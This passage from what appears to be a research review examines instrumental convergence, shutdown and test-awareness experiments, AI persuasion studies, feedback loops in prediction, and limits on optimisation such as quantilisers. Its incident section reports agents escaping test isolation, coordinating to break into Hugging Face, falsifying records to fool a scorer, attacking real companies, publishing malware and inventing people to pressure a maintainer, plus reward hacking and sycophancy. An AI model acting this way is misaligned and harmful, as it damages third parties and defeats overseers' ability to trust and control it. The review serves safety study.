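Rates can also be misleading if a model recognises that it is being tested. It might follow the rules more carefully, making the measured rate too low, or treat the obstacle as a puzzle it is supposed to solve, making the rate too high.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues searched their transcripts for signs that agents suspected a test and found 11 clear cases in 1,680 runs. In ten of them, the agent didn't take the shortcut. One Gemini 3.1 Pro agent wrote that it would fail an alignment test if it violated the policy. The search could find only suspicions expressed in readable text, so the true number may be higher.

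Migliarini and colleagues added the sentence "This is an evaluation" to the prompts of two Qwen models. The rate fell from 33.2% to 19.7% for the model with extended reasoning and barely changed for the other. The researchers suggest that the reasoning model adjusted its behaviour because of the cue. The evidence is weak, because that model's original rate had a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points across repeated runs.

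ShutdownMod uses real developer sessions partly to make its tests less obvious. Two other language models rated how likely each transcript was to come from a test, on a scale from 0 to 1. The developer sessions averaged 0.43 before the stop request and 0.79 after it. A reference set of real transcripts scored 0.81, while tasks from existing benchmarks scored above 0.9 throughout. The developer sessions therefore looked more realistic than the benchmark tasks, although the stop request made them look more like tests. These ratings don't measure whether the models under test noticed anything. Summerfield and colleagues similarly point out that a model's ability to sort other people's transcripts doesn't show that it knows when it is being tested itself.

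### What the results imply for instrumental convergence

According to the theorems about power-seeking, staying in operation helps with many different goals. ShutdownMod is a fairly close test of whether models act on this, because it interrupts 150 different tasks, and continuing would help complete almost any of them. The models nevertheless stopped in about 98% of cases. The most likely explanation is that developers also train models to follow instructions, and this usually outweighs the advantage of finishing. Thorstad's distinction between goals that would be useful and goals that agents pursue therefore matters for current models.

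The exceptions still fit the pattern we would expect from the thesis. Agents took shortcuts much more often when these helped with the task, and most often when nothing else would work. An agent that breaks a clear rule in 2% of suitable situations would break it about 20,000 times in a million. Most of those violations would presumably be minor, like moving credits between teams. None of these experiments supports the claim of catastrophic goal pursuit, on which Thorstad thinks the case for catastrophe depends.

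More reinforcement learning might make instrumental behaviour more common, since it rewards models for achieving results. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested this on 16 versions of a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at successive stages of training. Each version answered the same 76 prompts, and GPT-4o judged whether the answers contained reasoning such as justifying deception or evading shutdown.

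| Stage of training | Answers with instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| After training on example answers | 25.0% |
| After training on preferences | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The share of such answers was much lower at the end than at the start, so more reinforcement learning did not steadily increase it. The early peak is less certain, because it is only six prompts above the level before reinforcement learning began. A second judge also agreed with GPT-4o on just 55% of the answers at that point, while two judges guessing at random would agree on about 50%. The models only wrote text and had no tools.

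This training rewarded answers that a program could check, as in mathematics and coding, where power over the outside world does not help. The result may not carry over to agents rewarded in training for completing long projects that involve money, accounts and other people. Even the agents in *Instrumental Choices* worked on short tasks, while the theorems mainly concern agents patient enough to benefit from keeping their options open.

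In all these experiments, the model also receives its goal in the prompt, so an instruction to stop competes with another instruction. In the theoretical arguments, the more worrying agent is one that has acquired its own goal in training and would treat an instruction to stop as an obstacle. Biyani and colleagues suggest running their test on models deliberately trained to have such goals.

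## Measurements of how prediction systems influence people

Only studies of real people can show how much influence a prediction system has in practice. In most of these studies, researchers change a ranking, a feed or a conversation and observe what people then do or believe. This measures the system's ability to influence people, but not whether it has an incentive to use that ability.

### The power to redirect attention

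Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner proposed a measure of this ability in *Performative Power* (2022). A platform's performative power is the largest average change in people's behaviour that it could cause by changing its algorithm:

$$\text{PP} = \sup_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Q}|} \sum_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}\,\|z_{a_0}(q) - z_a(q)\|$$

Here *a*₀ is what the platform does now, 𝒜 is the set of alternatives, 𝒬 is the population and *z* is the behaviour of interest. On a video site, *z* could be how much of a certain genre viewers watch, or what kind of videos creators make. A platform can therefore have different amounts of power over different behaviours. The formula measures the size of each change but not its direction. If a new algorithm leads half the viewers to watch an hour more and the other half an hour less, the average change is one hour, although total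 viewing stays the same.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured a lower limit on this power for online search. Their experiment followed a long legal dispute in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and Google contested the Commission's data analysis.

The researchers asked 85 people to install a browser extension. On each search, the extension randomly either left the results page alone or rearranged it, for instance by swapping the first two results or hiding the advertisements. It added nothing to the page and delayed it by about 40 milliseconds. The researchers collected 45,625 usable clicks over five months, nearly all of them on Google.

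The result that Google ranked first got 43% of clicks in its usual place, 24% when the extension swapped it with the second result, and about 16% when swapped with the third. On searches where Google displayed a shopping box, advertisements, boxes and a drop of one place together cut the first result's clicks by 66%.

Whichever result was at the top got the most clicks. If a search engine learned only from clicks, they could therefore seem to confirm almost any order it had already chosen, so these rankings are close to stable in the sense used in performative prediction. Quality still mattered, because Google's first choice got more clicks at the top than the other results did when placed there.

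The researchers had contacted the participants personally, so the sample may not be typical, but the Commission had reported a similar effect in Britain for a drop of two places. Google's true power is probably larger, since the researchers tested only small changes that users wouldn't notice. But the experiment measured clicks, which are much easier to redirect than opinions, and it can't show why Google arranged its pages as it did.

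### Experiments on social media feeds

Social media platforms mostly rank posts by how likely people are to click, comment or keep watching. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the algorithmic one. These users saw quite different political content and used the platforms less, but their political attitudes didn't detectably change. Related experiments that hid reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources also found no detectable change in attitudes.

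Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) point out in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that switching an algorithm off may not undo the effects it has already had. In 2023 they randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Roughly a quarter had been using the chronological feed. Compared with those who stayed on it, those who switched to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Switching from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had no comparable effect.

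The algorithm promoted conservative posts, and people who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists. A chronological feed still shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so the algorithm's influence can continue after they stop using it. This is a good explanation of the difference, but the users had chosen their own settings before the experiment, so those who preferred the chronological feed may instead have been easier to influence. The estimates are also imprecise. The 4.7-point shift, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 8.7 points.

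Neither switch changed affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Experiments that re-ranked particular kinds of posts did change it. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that Piccardi and colleagues moved polarising posts down X's feed for ten days and narrowed the gap in warmth by 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Stray, Baker and colleagues' own experiment included 9,386 people using Facebook, Reddit and X and ran for six months around the 2024 election. Some people kept the normal feeds, and a browser extension gave the rest one of five alternatives. These included promoting posts likely to appeal to both parties, demoting insults and outrage, and adding news from credible sources.

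Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap by about 1.5 degrees. That effect is small, but the gap has grown by only about 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence, and users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

The studies may disagree partly because a chronological feed can contain as much hostility as an algorithmic one, while the re-ranking experiments targeted hostile or conciliatory posts directly. The studies also measured different things. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that views on current events are less rigid than party loyalty, which would explain why they found a shift in those views but not in party loyalty.

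A platform that ranks posts by engagement has an incentive to polarise its users only if polarised users engage more. The alternative rankings tested by Stray and colleagues reduced active use by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 on X. The incentive may therefore be weak and may differ between platforms, though the new posts could also have changed how long people stayed for reasons unrelated to polarisation. On X, the algorithmic feed raised engagement and shifted opinions, but the experiment doesn't show that the shift in opinions caused the rise in engagement, which an incentive to change users would require.

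### AI systems against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

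| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | about 13 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the proposals themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The best debaters could win £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI system and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement afterwards was too small to distinguish from chance.

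The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI system by 21.3 pence.

The AI systems seem to have been more persuasive mainly because they wrote more. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI systems write short messages at human speed, the systems did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. However, this figure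 comes from only 13 averages, and the restriction changed length and speed together, so the results don't isolate the effect of the number of claims.

Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Whether people thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much it had.

Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. One conversation seems to have little lasting influence, but nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations have a cumulative effect.

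*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found insufficient evidence of an overall difference between language models and people. This is compatible with the result from Hackenburg and colleagues, because the meta-analysis found that results varied greatly and may depend on the subject and on how interactive the exchange is. Hackenburg and colleagues tested newer models in live conversation, where writing speed is a large advantage. Their participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, so a friend or a family doctor might be more persuasive than the debaters were. The experiments show what the models can do when instructed to persuade, but they are no evidence that the models try to change people's minds unprompted.

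### Whether predicting the listener helps

The evidence is mixed on whether AI systems persuade people mainly by predicting what will appeal to each of them. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent, but that other large studies found little benefit from tailored messages over good generic ones.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg, tested three ways of personalising a model. The researchers put a participant's initial views into the prompt, trained models on data about participants' views and backgrounds, or used such data to train a reward model that picked the most persuasive reply. Personalisation made the models more persuasive, but much less so than using a larger model or training a model specifically to persuade. The methods that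 increased persuasion most also tended to increase the amount of information in the conversation.

An appeal based on a wrong prediction about its recipient can be less effective than a generic one. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), donation appeals tailored to the recipient raised more than generic appeals in one study but not in another. Appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both studies.

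These comparisons measure how much a profile adds to a chatbot's persuasive power, but not how much comes from responding to each objection as the person raises it, which a chatbot can do without a profile. They suggest that a company can influence people without detailed records about them, so restricting the use of personal data would probably remove only a small part of a chatbot's persuasive power.

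### Forecasts that create their own evidence

An institution can also influence people by acting on predictions about them. Suppose a city has two districts, North and South, with 100 offences each per month. The city has ten patrols, and each patrol records 5% of the offences in its district. One month, with five patrols in each district, the police happen to record 26 offences in North and 24 in South. From then on, forecasting software adds up each district's past records and predicts more recorded crime in the district with the higher total, and the police send seven of the ten patrols there.

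| Month | Patrols in North and South | Offences recorded in North and South | North's share of all records so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the forecasts | 5 and 5 | 26 and 24 | 52% |
| 1 | 7 and 3 | 35 and 15 | 61% |
| 2 | 7 and 3 | 35 and 15 | 64% |
| 12 | 7 and 3 | 35 and 15 | 69% |

The forecast is right every month, although the two districts have the same amount of crime. If the police had happened to record 24 offences in North and 26 in South at the start, South would have become the hotspot and the software would have been right just as often.

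People usually look for a fault in a forecast when it doesn't match the outcome. In this city the forecast does match, because the extra patrols produce the records that confirm it. An official who carefully checks the software against the figures will trust it more, and might send an eighth patrol. If the police had kept five patrols in each district, the records would have stayed roughly equal and the mistake would have become obvious. A police force could therefore test the software by ignoring its forecasts in some randomly chosen weeks.

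Patrols may also deter crime, which would counteract the feedback loop. But with seven patrols in North and three in South, South would record more crime than North only if North had fewer than 43% as many actual offences as South.

In policing, the forecast may change only what the police record, but in lending and medicine it can change the outcome itself. For example, a borrower who is forecast to default may be charged a high interest rate and default because of it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* describes a model that predicts which patients will die. If doctors withdraw life-saving treatment from patients with a poor forecast, those patients die and the forecast looks correct. Even a worthless model would seem reliable, because nobody finds out which patients would have recovered with treatment.

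### Predictions meant to change the outcome

Some predictions should affect outcomes. Hospitals, for example, predict which patients are likely to be readmitted soon after going home so that staff can give them extra care and prevent it. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk under ordinary care, and they receive extra care that halves the risk. About 20 of them return instead of 40, so the forecast looks badly wrong even though it helped prevent about 20 readmissions. If the hospital retrains the model on these results without recording who got extra care, the model may rate similar patients as low-risk, and the hospital may stop helping them.

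The accuracy of a forecast in use is therefore weak evidence of whether its influence is good. To judge that, the hospital needs to know what would have happened without the forecast. *When Predictions Shape Reality* describes Khosrowi's objection to two simpler policies. If developers welcome useful influence, their values may shape a model in ways that make it less credible, but if they always try to correct for influence, they may lose its benefits.

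### What European law counts as manipulation

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, includes a ban on some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. To enforce it, a regulator would have to show that a system used such a technique and that this appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision. The regulator would also have to show that people made a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that this caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to.

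A second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It doesn't require a manipulative technique, but the system must materially distort people's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Both bans apply whether this distortion is the system's objective or its effect, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that a company intended it. It is less clear whether a technique counts as "purposefully" manipulative if a chatbot learned it from users' ratings and nobody designed it.

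Randomised experiments are well suited to showing that people would otherwise have decided differently. For example, swapping two search results redirected about 19 of every 100 clicks. But ranking results is not obviously a manipulative technique, and clicking a different result rarely causes the person searching significant harm. A chatbot that persuades people with false claims might count as deceptive, but a regulator would still have to show that the falsehoods impaired people's decisions, which is difficult when true claims persuade about as well.

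Average effects could also hide the worst cases. If a real chatbot gave harmful advice only to a few susceptible users, as the one trained by Williams and colleagues did in simulation, an experiment on a cross-section of its users would probably find very little. To detect the harm, the regulator would have to compare how the chatbot treated vulnerable users with how it treated everyone else, which would probably require the company's records.

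## What incident reports show about systems in use

Incident reports describe behaviour that nobody was looking for and that affected real people or companies, whereas the experiments on simulated users and office tasks used settings that researchers designed to reveal a particular behaviour. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) have published several detailed incident reports. Only one concerns a product in ordinary use, a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. In the others, models under test acted against real organisations.

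### A chatbot rewarded for approval

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI trains its chatbots with several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier OpenAI post, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

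OpenAI's checks before the release had much the same weakness as its training. It gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But users' approval was also part of what the training had rewarded, so this test was unlikely to reveal that the model had become too sycophantic. Other tests looked good too, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the favourable user data, and later called this the wrong decision.

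OpenAI's diagnosis is plausible, and it fits the experiments in which Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on simulated ratings. But OpenAI calls it an early assessment and reports no comparison with a version trained without the ratings, so we don't know how much the ratings contributed. It also doesn't report whether the flattery changed what anyone believed or did. The case is better evidence of an over-optimised proxy than of a system learning to change its users.

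### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent had to use a specified flaw to obtain a secret string. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, without internet access, but many found ways to exchange messages and get online. Hundreds then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

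In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

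Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test would score them, whereas Fortune (2026) described the attack in July as an attempt to steal the answers. The agents had worked out how to produce the flags without using the specified flaws, but after reading a paper about ExploitGym, they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Many had tasks that were impossible by the permitted method, so they looked for a general way to fool the scorer and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face.

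The researchers had AI systems classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
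| Resetting the program the agent had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The classifiers labelled the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or earlier attempts as the main motive for about 30. These labels came from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the researchers didn't have time to check them carefully.

The attack could not have improved the agents' scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's scorer never checked how an agent had obtained its flag. The agents were responding to a rule that they wrongly thought existed. A developer who had studied only the real scorer's incentives would therefore not have foreseen the attack.

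Agents often wrote that the attack was out of scope, so misunderstanding the limits of the task doesn't explain it. A few refused to take part, but Wijk and colleagues found none that tried to alert a human. Many agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, almost always to deceive the automated scorer. They rarely wrote about hiding anything from people.

### Habits that training may have rewarded

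OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board. Both findings suggest that agents turned to forbidden methods after failing to find a permitted one.

In its technical report, OpenAI describes similar behaviour during training. Some training tasks were impossible by accident, such as a spreadsheet task in May that depended on online files the agent couldn't reach. In another case, an agent had to set the time of a post on a mock social network, but the interface didn't allow it. The agent took control of the underlying system, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over a training run that contributed to the research model. Agents also shared more data through unauthorised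 channels, which the company attributes to earlier training in which they were supposed to collaborate.

We would expect these trends if training rewarded cheating, though models also become more capable during training and might find more shortcuts for that reason alone. An Anthropic experiment provides more direct evidence. According to Financiarul's Romanian news report *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, the company repeatedly rewarded a model for exploiting known loopholes. The model then became more willing to break rules in new simulations, and in one cybersecurity exercise it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the right answers.

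The same report describes an argument by Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two co-authors that an agent failed the July test whether it admitted defeat or was caught cheating. If a pass is worth 1 and either failure is worth 0, even a 1% chance of fooling the scorer makes cheating the better choice. If admitting defeat were worth 0.5, cheating would be the better choice only if its chance of success were above 50%. But the July runs were tests, not training, so their scoring could have influenced the agents only if the agents reasoned about it or had learned from similar scoring earlier.

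### Real companies mistaken for part of a test

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models' task was to find a flag on another machine in a fictional network. The prompt described a simulation without internet access, but the test was misconfigured and the models were online.

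The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs. Each time, it eventually recognised that the company's system was real but carried on, and in two of the runs it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that it might be on the real internet, then concluded that it was not, partly because it took the date, 2026, to be made up. It published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. It needed an account to publish the software, so it tried to get money for a phone number, and stopped when it found a way to open the account without one. Getting the money was an instrumental goal in the ordinary sense, and the model pursued it only while it seemed useful.

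Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, and says it saw no model pursuing a goal of its own. The false information in the prompt explains well why the models began attacking real systems, but it explains less well why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that the systems were real. The research model's restraint may be a sign of progress, but Anthropic cautions that this was not a controlled comparison, since each model faced a different scenario.

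AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which the institute deliberately gave agents internet access. The institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

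In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone or forbidden it to involve real people. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the limits of the task. In others, it took unsanctioned actions even though it had the instructions it needed, so the faulty prompt doesn't fully explain its behaviour.

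### Which explanation fits best

Faulty tests gave the models the opportunity to misbehave and some of the reason. OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software from its public products. This result is preliminary, and OpenAI changed several things at once, but it is consistent with the effect of blocking the official route in *Instrumental Choices*. However, GPT-5.5 reported in that experiment that the task was impossible, and a faulty test doesn't explain why other agents cheat instead.

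The instrumental convergence thesis explains why agents with many different tasks all sought information, credentials and access to computers. However, all the tasks came from one test, and the agents expected the same scorer to judge them, so the similarity is unsurprising and is weak evidence about agents with unrelated goals.

The agents' behaviour also fits poorly with a drive to survive. Some volunteered for experiments that could crash their own runs, because the results might help others. One reasoned that its prospects were already close to zero. An agent in that position has little to gain from continuing, so its choice doesn't refute the thesis. But it suggests that the agents did not value survival for its own sake.

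Reward hacking learned in training seems the best explanation of why OpenAI's agents kept cheating when they could have stopped. It is compatible with the other two explanations. Training could have taught agents to look for forbidden routes, while the impossible tasks gave them a reason to look and they sought credentials first because credentials were useful. The evidence for learned reward hacking is much weaker for Anthropic's models, because the incident reports from Anthropic and AISI don't trace the behaviour to particular rewards.

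### Missing rates, controls and motives

The reported numbers can't be turned into a general rate. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 are about one in 23,500 and AISI's ten out of 122 are about one in 12, but the two reviews covered different tests and models. AISI's runs also weren't independent, since some agents reused accounts and files that earlier agents had left behind.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the first review had missed. The company then ran a larger search of roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. This suggests that Claude rarely did comparable damage, but it doesn't show how often a model would behave this way given the same opportunity. Claude also did the closer reading of the 9.2 million transcripts flagged in the first stage, and could have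 missed things. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). We can't calculate a rate from that figure either without knowing how many runs OpenAI reviewed.

Why the agents attacked also remains uncertain. Wijk and colleagues thought the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, while OpenAI, in an account published the same day, named looking up solutions online as a primary driver. Both accounts rely on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect how they reached their decisions. Researchers could test whether the agents' belief about the scorer caused the attack by correcting that belief in some runs and seeing whether those agents still attacked. Wijk and colleagues couldn't do this because they had no access to the research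 model.

They had six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes. But their agreement with the company excluded studying how the behaviour arose in training, so the evidence that training rewarded it comes mainly from OpenAI.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate the motives behind the worst ones, ideally with independent researchers. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its findings without prior approval, subject to limited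 redactions. Investigators with such access might be able to repeat an incident safely while changing one condition at a time, such as by giving agents credit for reporting that a task is impossible.

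## Limits on how hard a system optimises and how much it changes

Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had tasks they could not complete by the permitted method, and they kept looking for another way to pass. Developers can repair faulty tasks, but they will miss some. A more general remedy is to limit how hard the system searches, so that one with a flawed objective stops before it reaches the strangest ways of scoring well. Some proposals limit how selective the system is among its options, or how far its behaviour departs from that of a trusted model. Others limit how much it changes its surroundings.

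### Choosing at random from the best trusted plans

In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk, proposed an agent called a quantiliser. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the idea with an agent whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. A maximiser would pick the most profitable trading plan it could find. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution, a trusted source of plans, such as those human traders would think of. It ranks these plans by expected profit and picks one at random from the best fraction *q*.

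With *q* = 0.01, all its choices come from a hundredth of the base distribution, so it picks any given plan at most 100 times as often as the base would. If *c* is the harm a plan does, and is never negative, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantiliser}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c]$$

If one human plan in a million would crash the market, the quantiliser picks such a plan at most one time in 10,000. This holds even if that plan is the most profitable, in which case a maximiser would always choose it. Nobody has to know in advance which plans are harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple.

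The guarantee gives no useful protection if the base isn't safe enough. If one human plan in 50 breaks the law, and the illegal plans are the most profitable, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 always breaks the law. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where trusted distributions would come from. Language models face this difficulty in practice, because a model trained to imitate internet text will imitate careless and malicious writers too. Someone also has to choose *q*. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which applies quantilisation to agents whose reward signal is sometimes wrong, leaves open the question of when an agent could adjust its own threshold as it learns.

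The limit applies to rare successes as well as rare disasters. If the base would propose a cure for a disease once in a billion attempts, the quantiliser proposes it at most once in 10 million attempts.

Developers of language models use a closely related method when they generate *n* answers and keep the one with the highest score. They then choose any given answer at most *n* times as often as the model would produce it, so the best of 100 has the same worst-case guarantee as a quantiliser with *q* = 0.01. This is why invented citations did little harm in the earlier choice among 100 answers but spoiled the choice among 3,000. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) presents an algorithm for deciding how selective to be, and reports that this kind of hedging reduces reward hacking with little extra computation.

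### Harm that builds up over many choices

The guarantee covers a single choice. If a quantiliser makes 10,000 independent choices, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster, it has a 63% chance of causing at least one, compared with 1% for the base distribution.

Quantilisers are less safe when plans have several steps. Suppose an agent can steal from an account by taking three unusual steps, and the base would take each of them 1% of the time, so that it commits the theft once in a million attempts. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 that chooses each step separately commits the theft every time if the dishonest step always scores highest. MIRI acknowledges that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games.

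A designer can restore the original limit by having the agent choose whole plans, but this makes long projects very hard. If the base distribution gets each of 20 steps right half the time, about one in a million of its plans succeeds. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 would then succeed about once in 10,000 attempts. An Alignment Forum post, *quantilal control for finite mdps*, extends quantilisation to repeated decisions, assuming that costs are independent, and gives an efficient algorithm for finding the policy. This makes the computation manageable, at least in small environments, but it doesn't make a weak base distribution any better at long projects.

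### Why "good enough" can still be extreme

In 1956 the economist Herbert Simon described a simpler kind of restraint, called satisficing, in which an agent takes the first option that exceeds some threshold. An agent that needs only 100 paperclips would seem to have no reason to take over the steel industry.

However, a threshold sets only a minimum. Taking over the steel industry also yields 100 paperclips, so whether a satisficer does it depends on the order in which it considers its options. A demanding threshold can rule out modest plans. If the agent has to be 99.9999% sure of getting its paperclips, ordering them from a shop may be too unreliable, while running several heavily guarded factories might meet the threshold.

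Lowering the threshold doesn't necessarily make an agent easier to switch off, either. The robot described earlier can switch itself off or enter one of three rooms, with rewards of 10, 6, 3 and 1 assigned in some order. If it picks at random among the end states worth at least 5, switching off is acceptable under half of the assignments, and the robot then picks it half the time, so it switches off 25% of the time overall. If the threshold drops to 2, switching off is acceptable under three quarters of the assignments, and the robot then picks it a third of the time, which is again 25%. A maximiser also switches off under 25% of the assignments. Turner and Tadepalli's retargetability argument therefore applies to this satisficer as much as to the maximiser.

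Goodhart's law also applies to agents that choose at random among actions whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if very large errors in the score are common enough, and independent of true quality, raising the threshold eventually brings the average quality of the chosen actions back to that of actions chosen without a threshold.

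A satisficer is safer if it draws plans at random from a trusted base distribution until it finds an acceptable one. If one plan in five is acceptable, no plan becomes more than five times as likely as before. But this agent is a quantiliser with *q* = 0.2, and its safety comes from the base distribution.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes an aspiration-based agent, which has to bring the expected totals of several measures into a target range. For example, it might have to make 95 to 105 paperclips while using at most a kilogram of steel. Many policies will usually meet such a target, so designers can use a separate safety criterion to choose among them. The upper limits improve on a bare minimum, because taking over the steel industry would miss the target. But the targets concern averages, so a 1% chance of 10,000 paperclips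 and a 99% chance of none would average 100 and meet the paperclip target. The targets also can't rule out damage to anything the designers forgot to measure.

Shah and colleagues expect satisficers and quantilisers to perform so much worse than ordinary agents that they won't be cost-effective, because these methods weaken an agent's planning everywhere, even on tasks where its objective is good. They add that most methods of limiting optimisation remain untested on frontier systems, with the exception of MONA, which limits how far ahead training optimises. Their judgement seems right for a general assistant, but it is less convincing where ordinary choices are already acceptable and mistakes can do serious damage, as when a grid operator picks among settings that its engineers would be happy to use.

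### Penalties for leaving a base model behind

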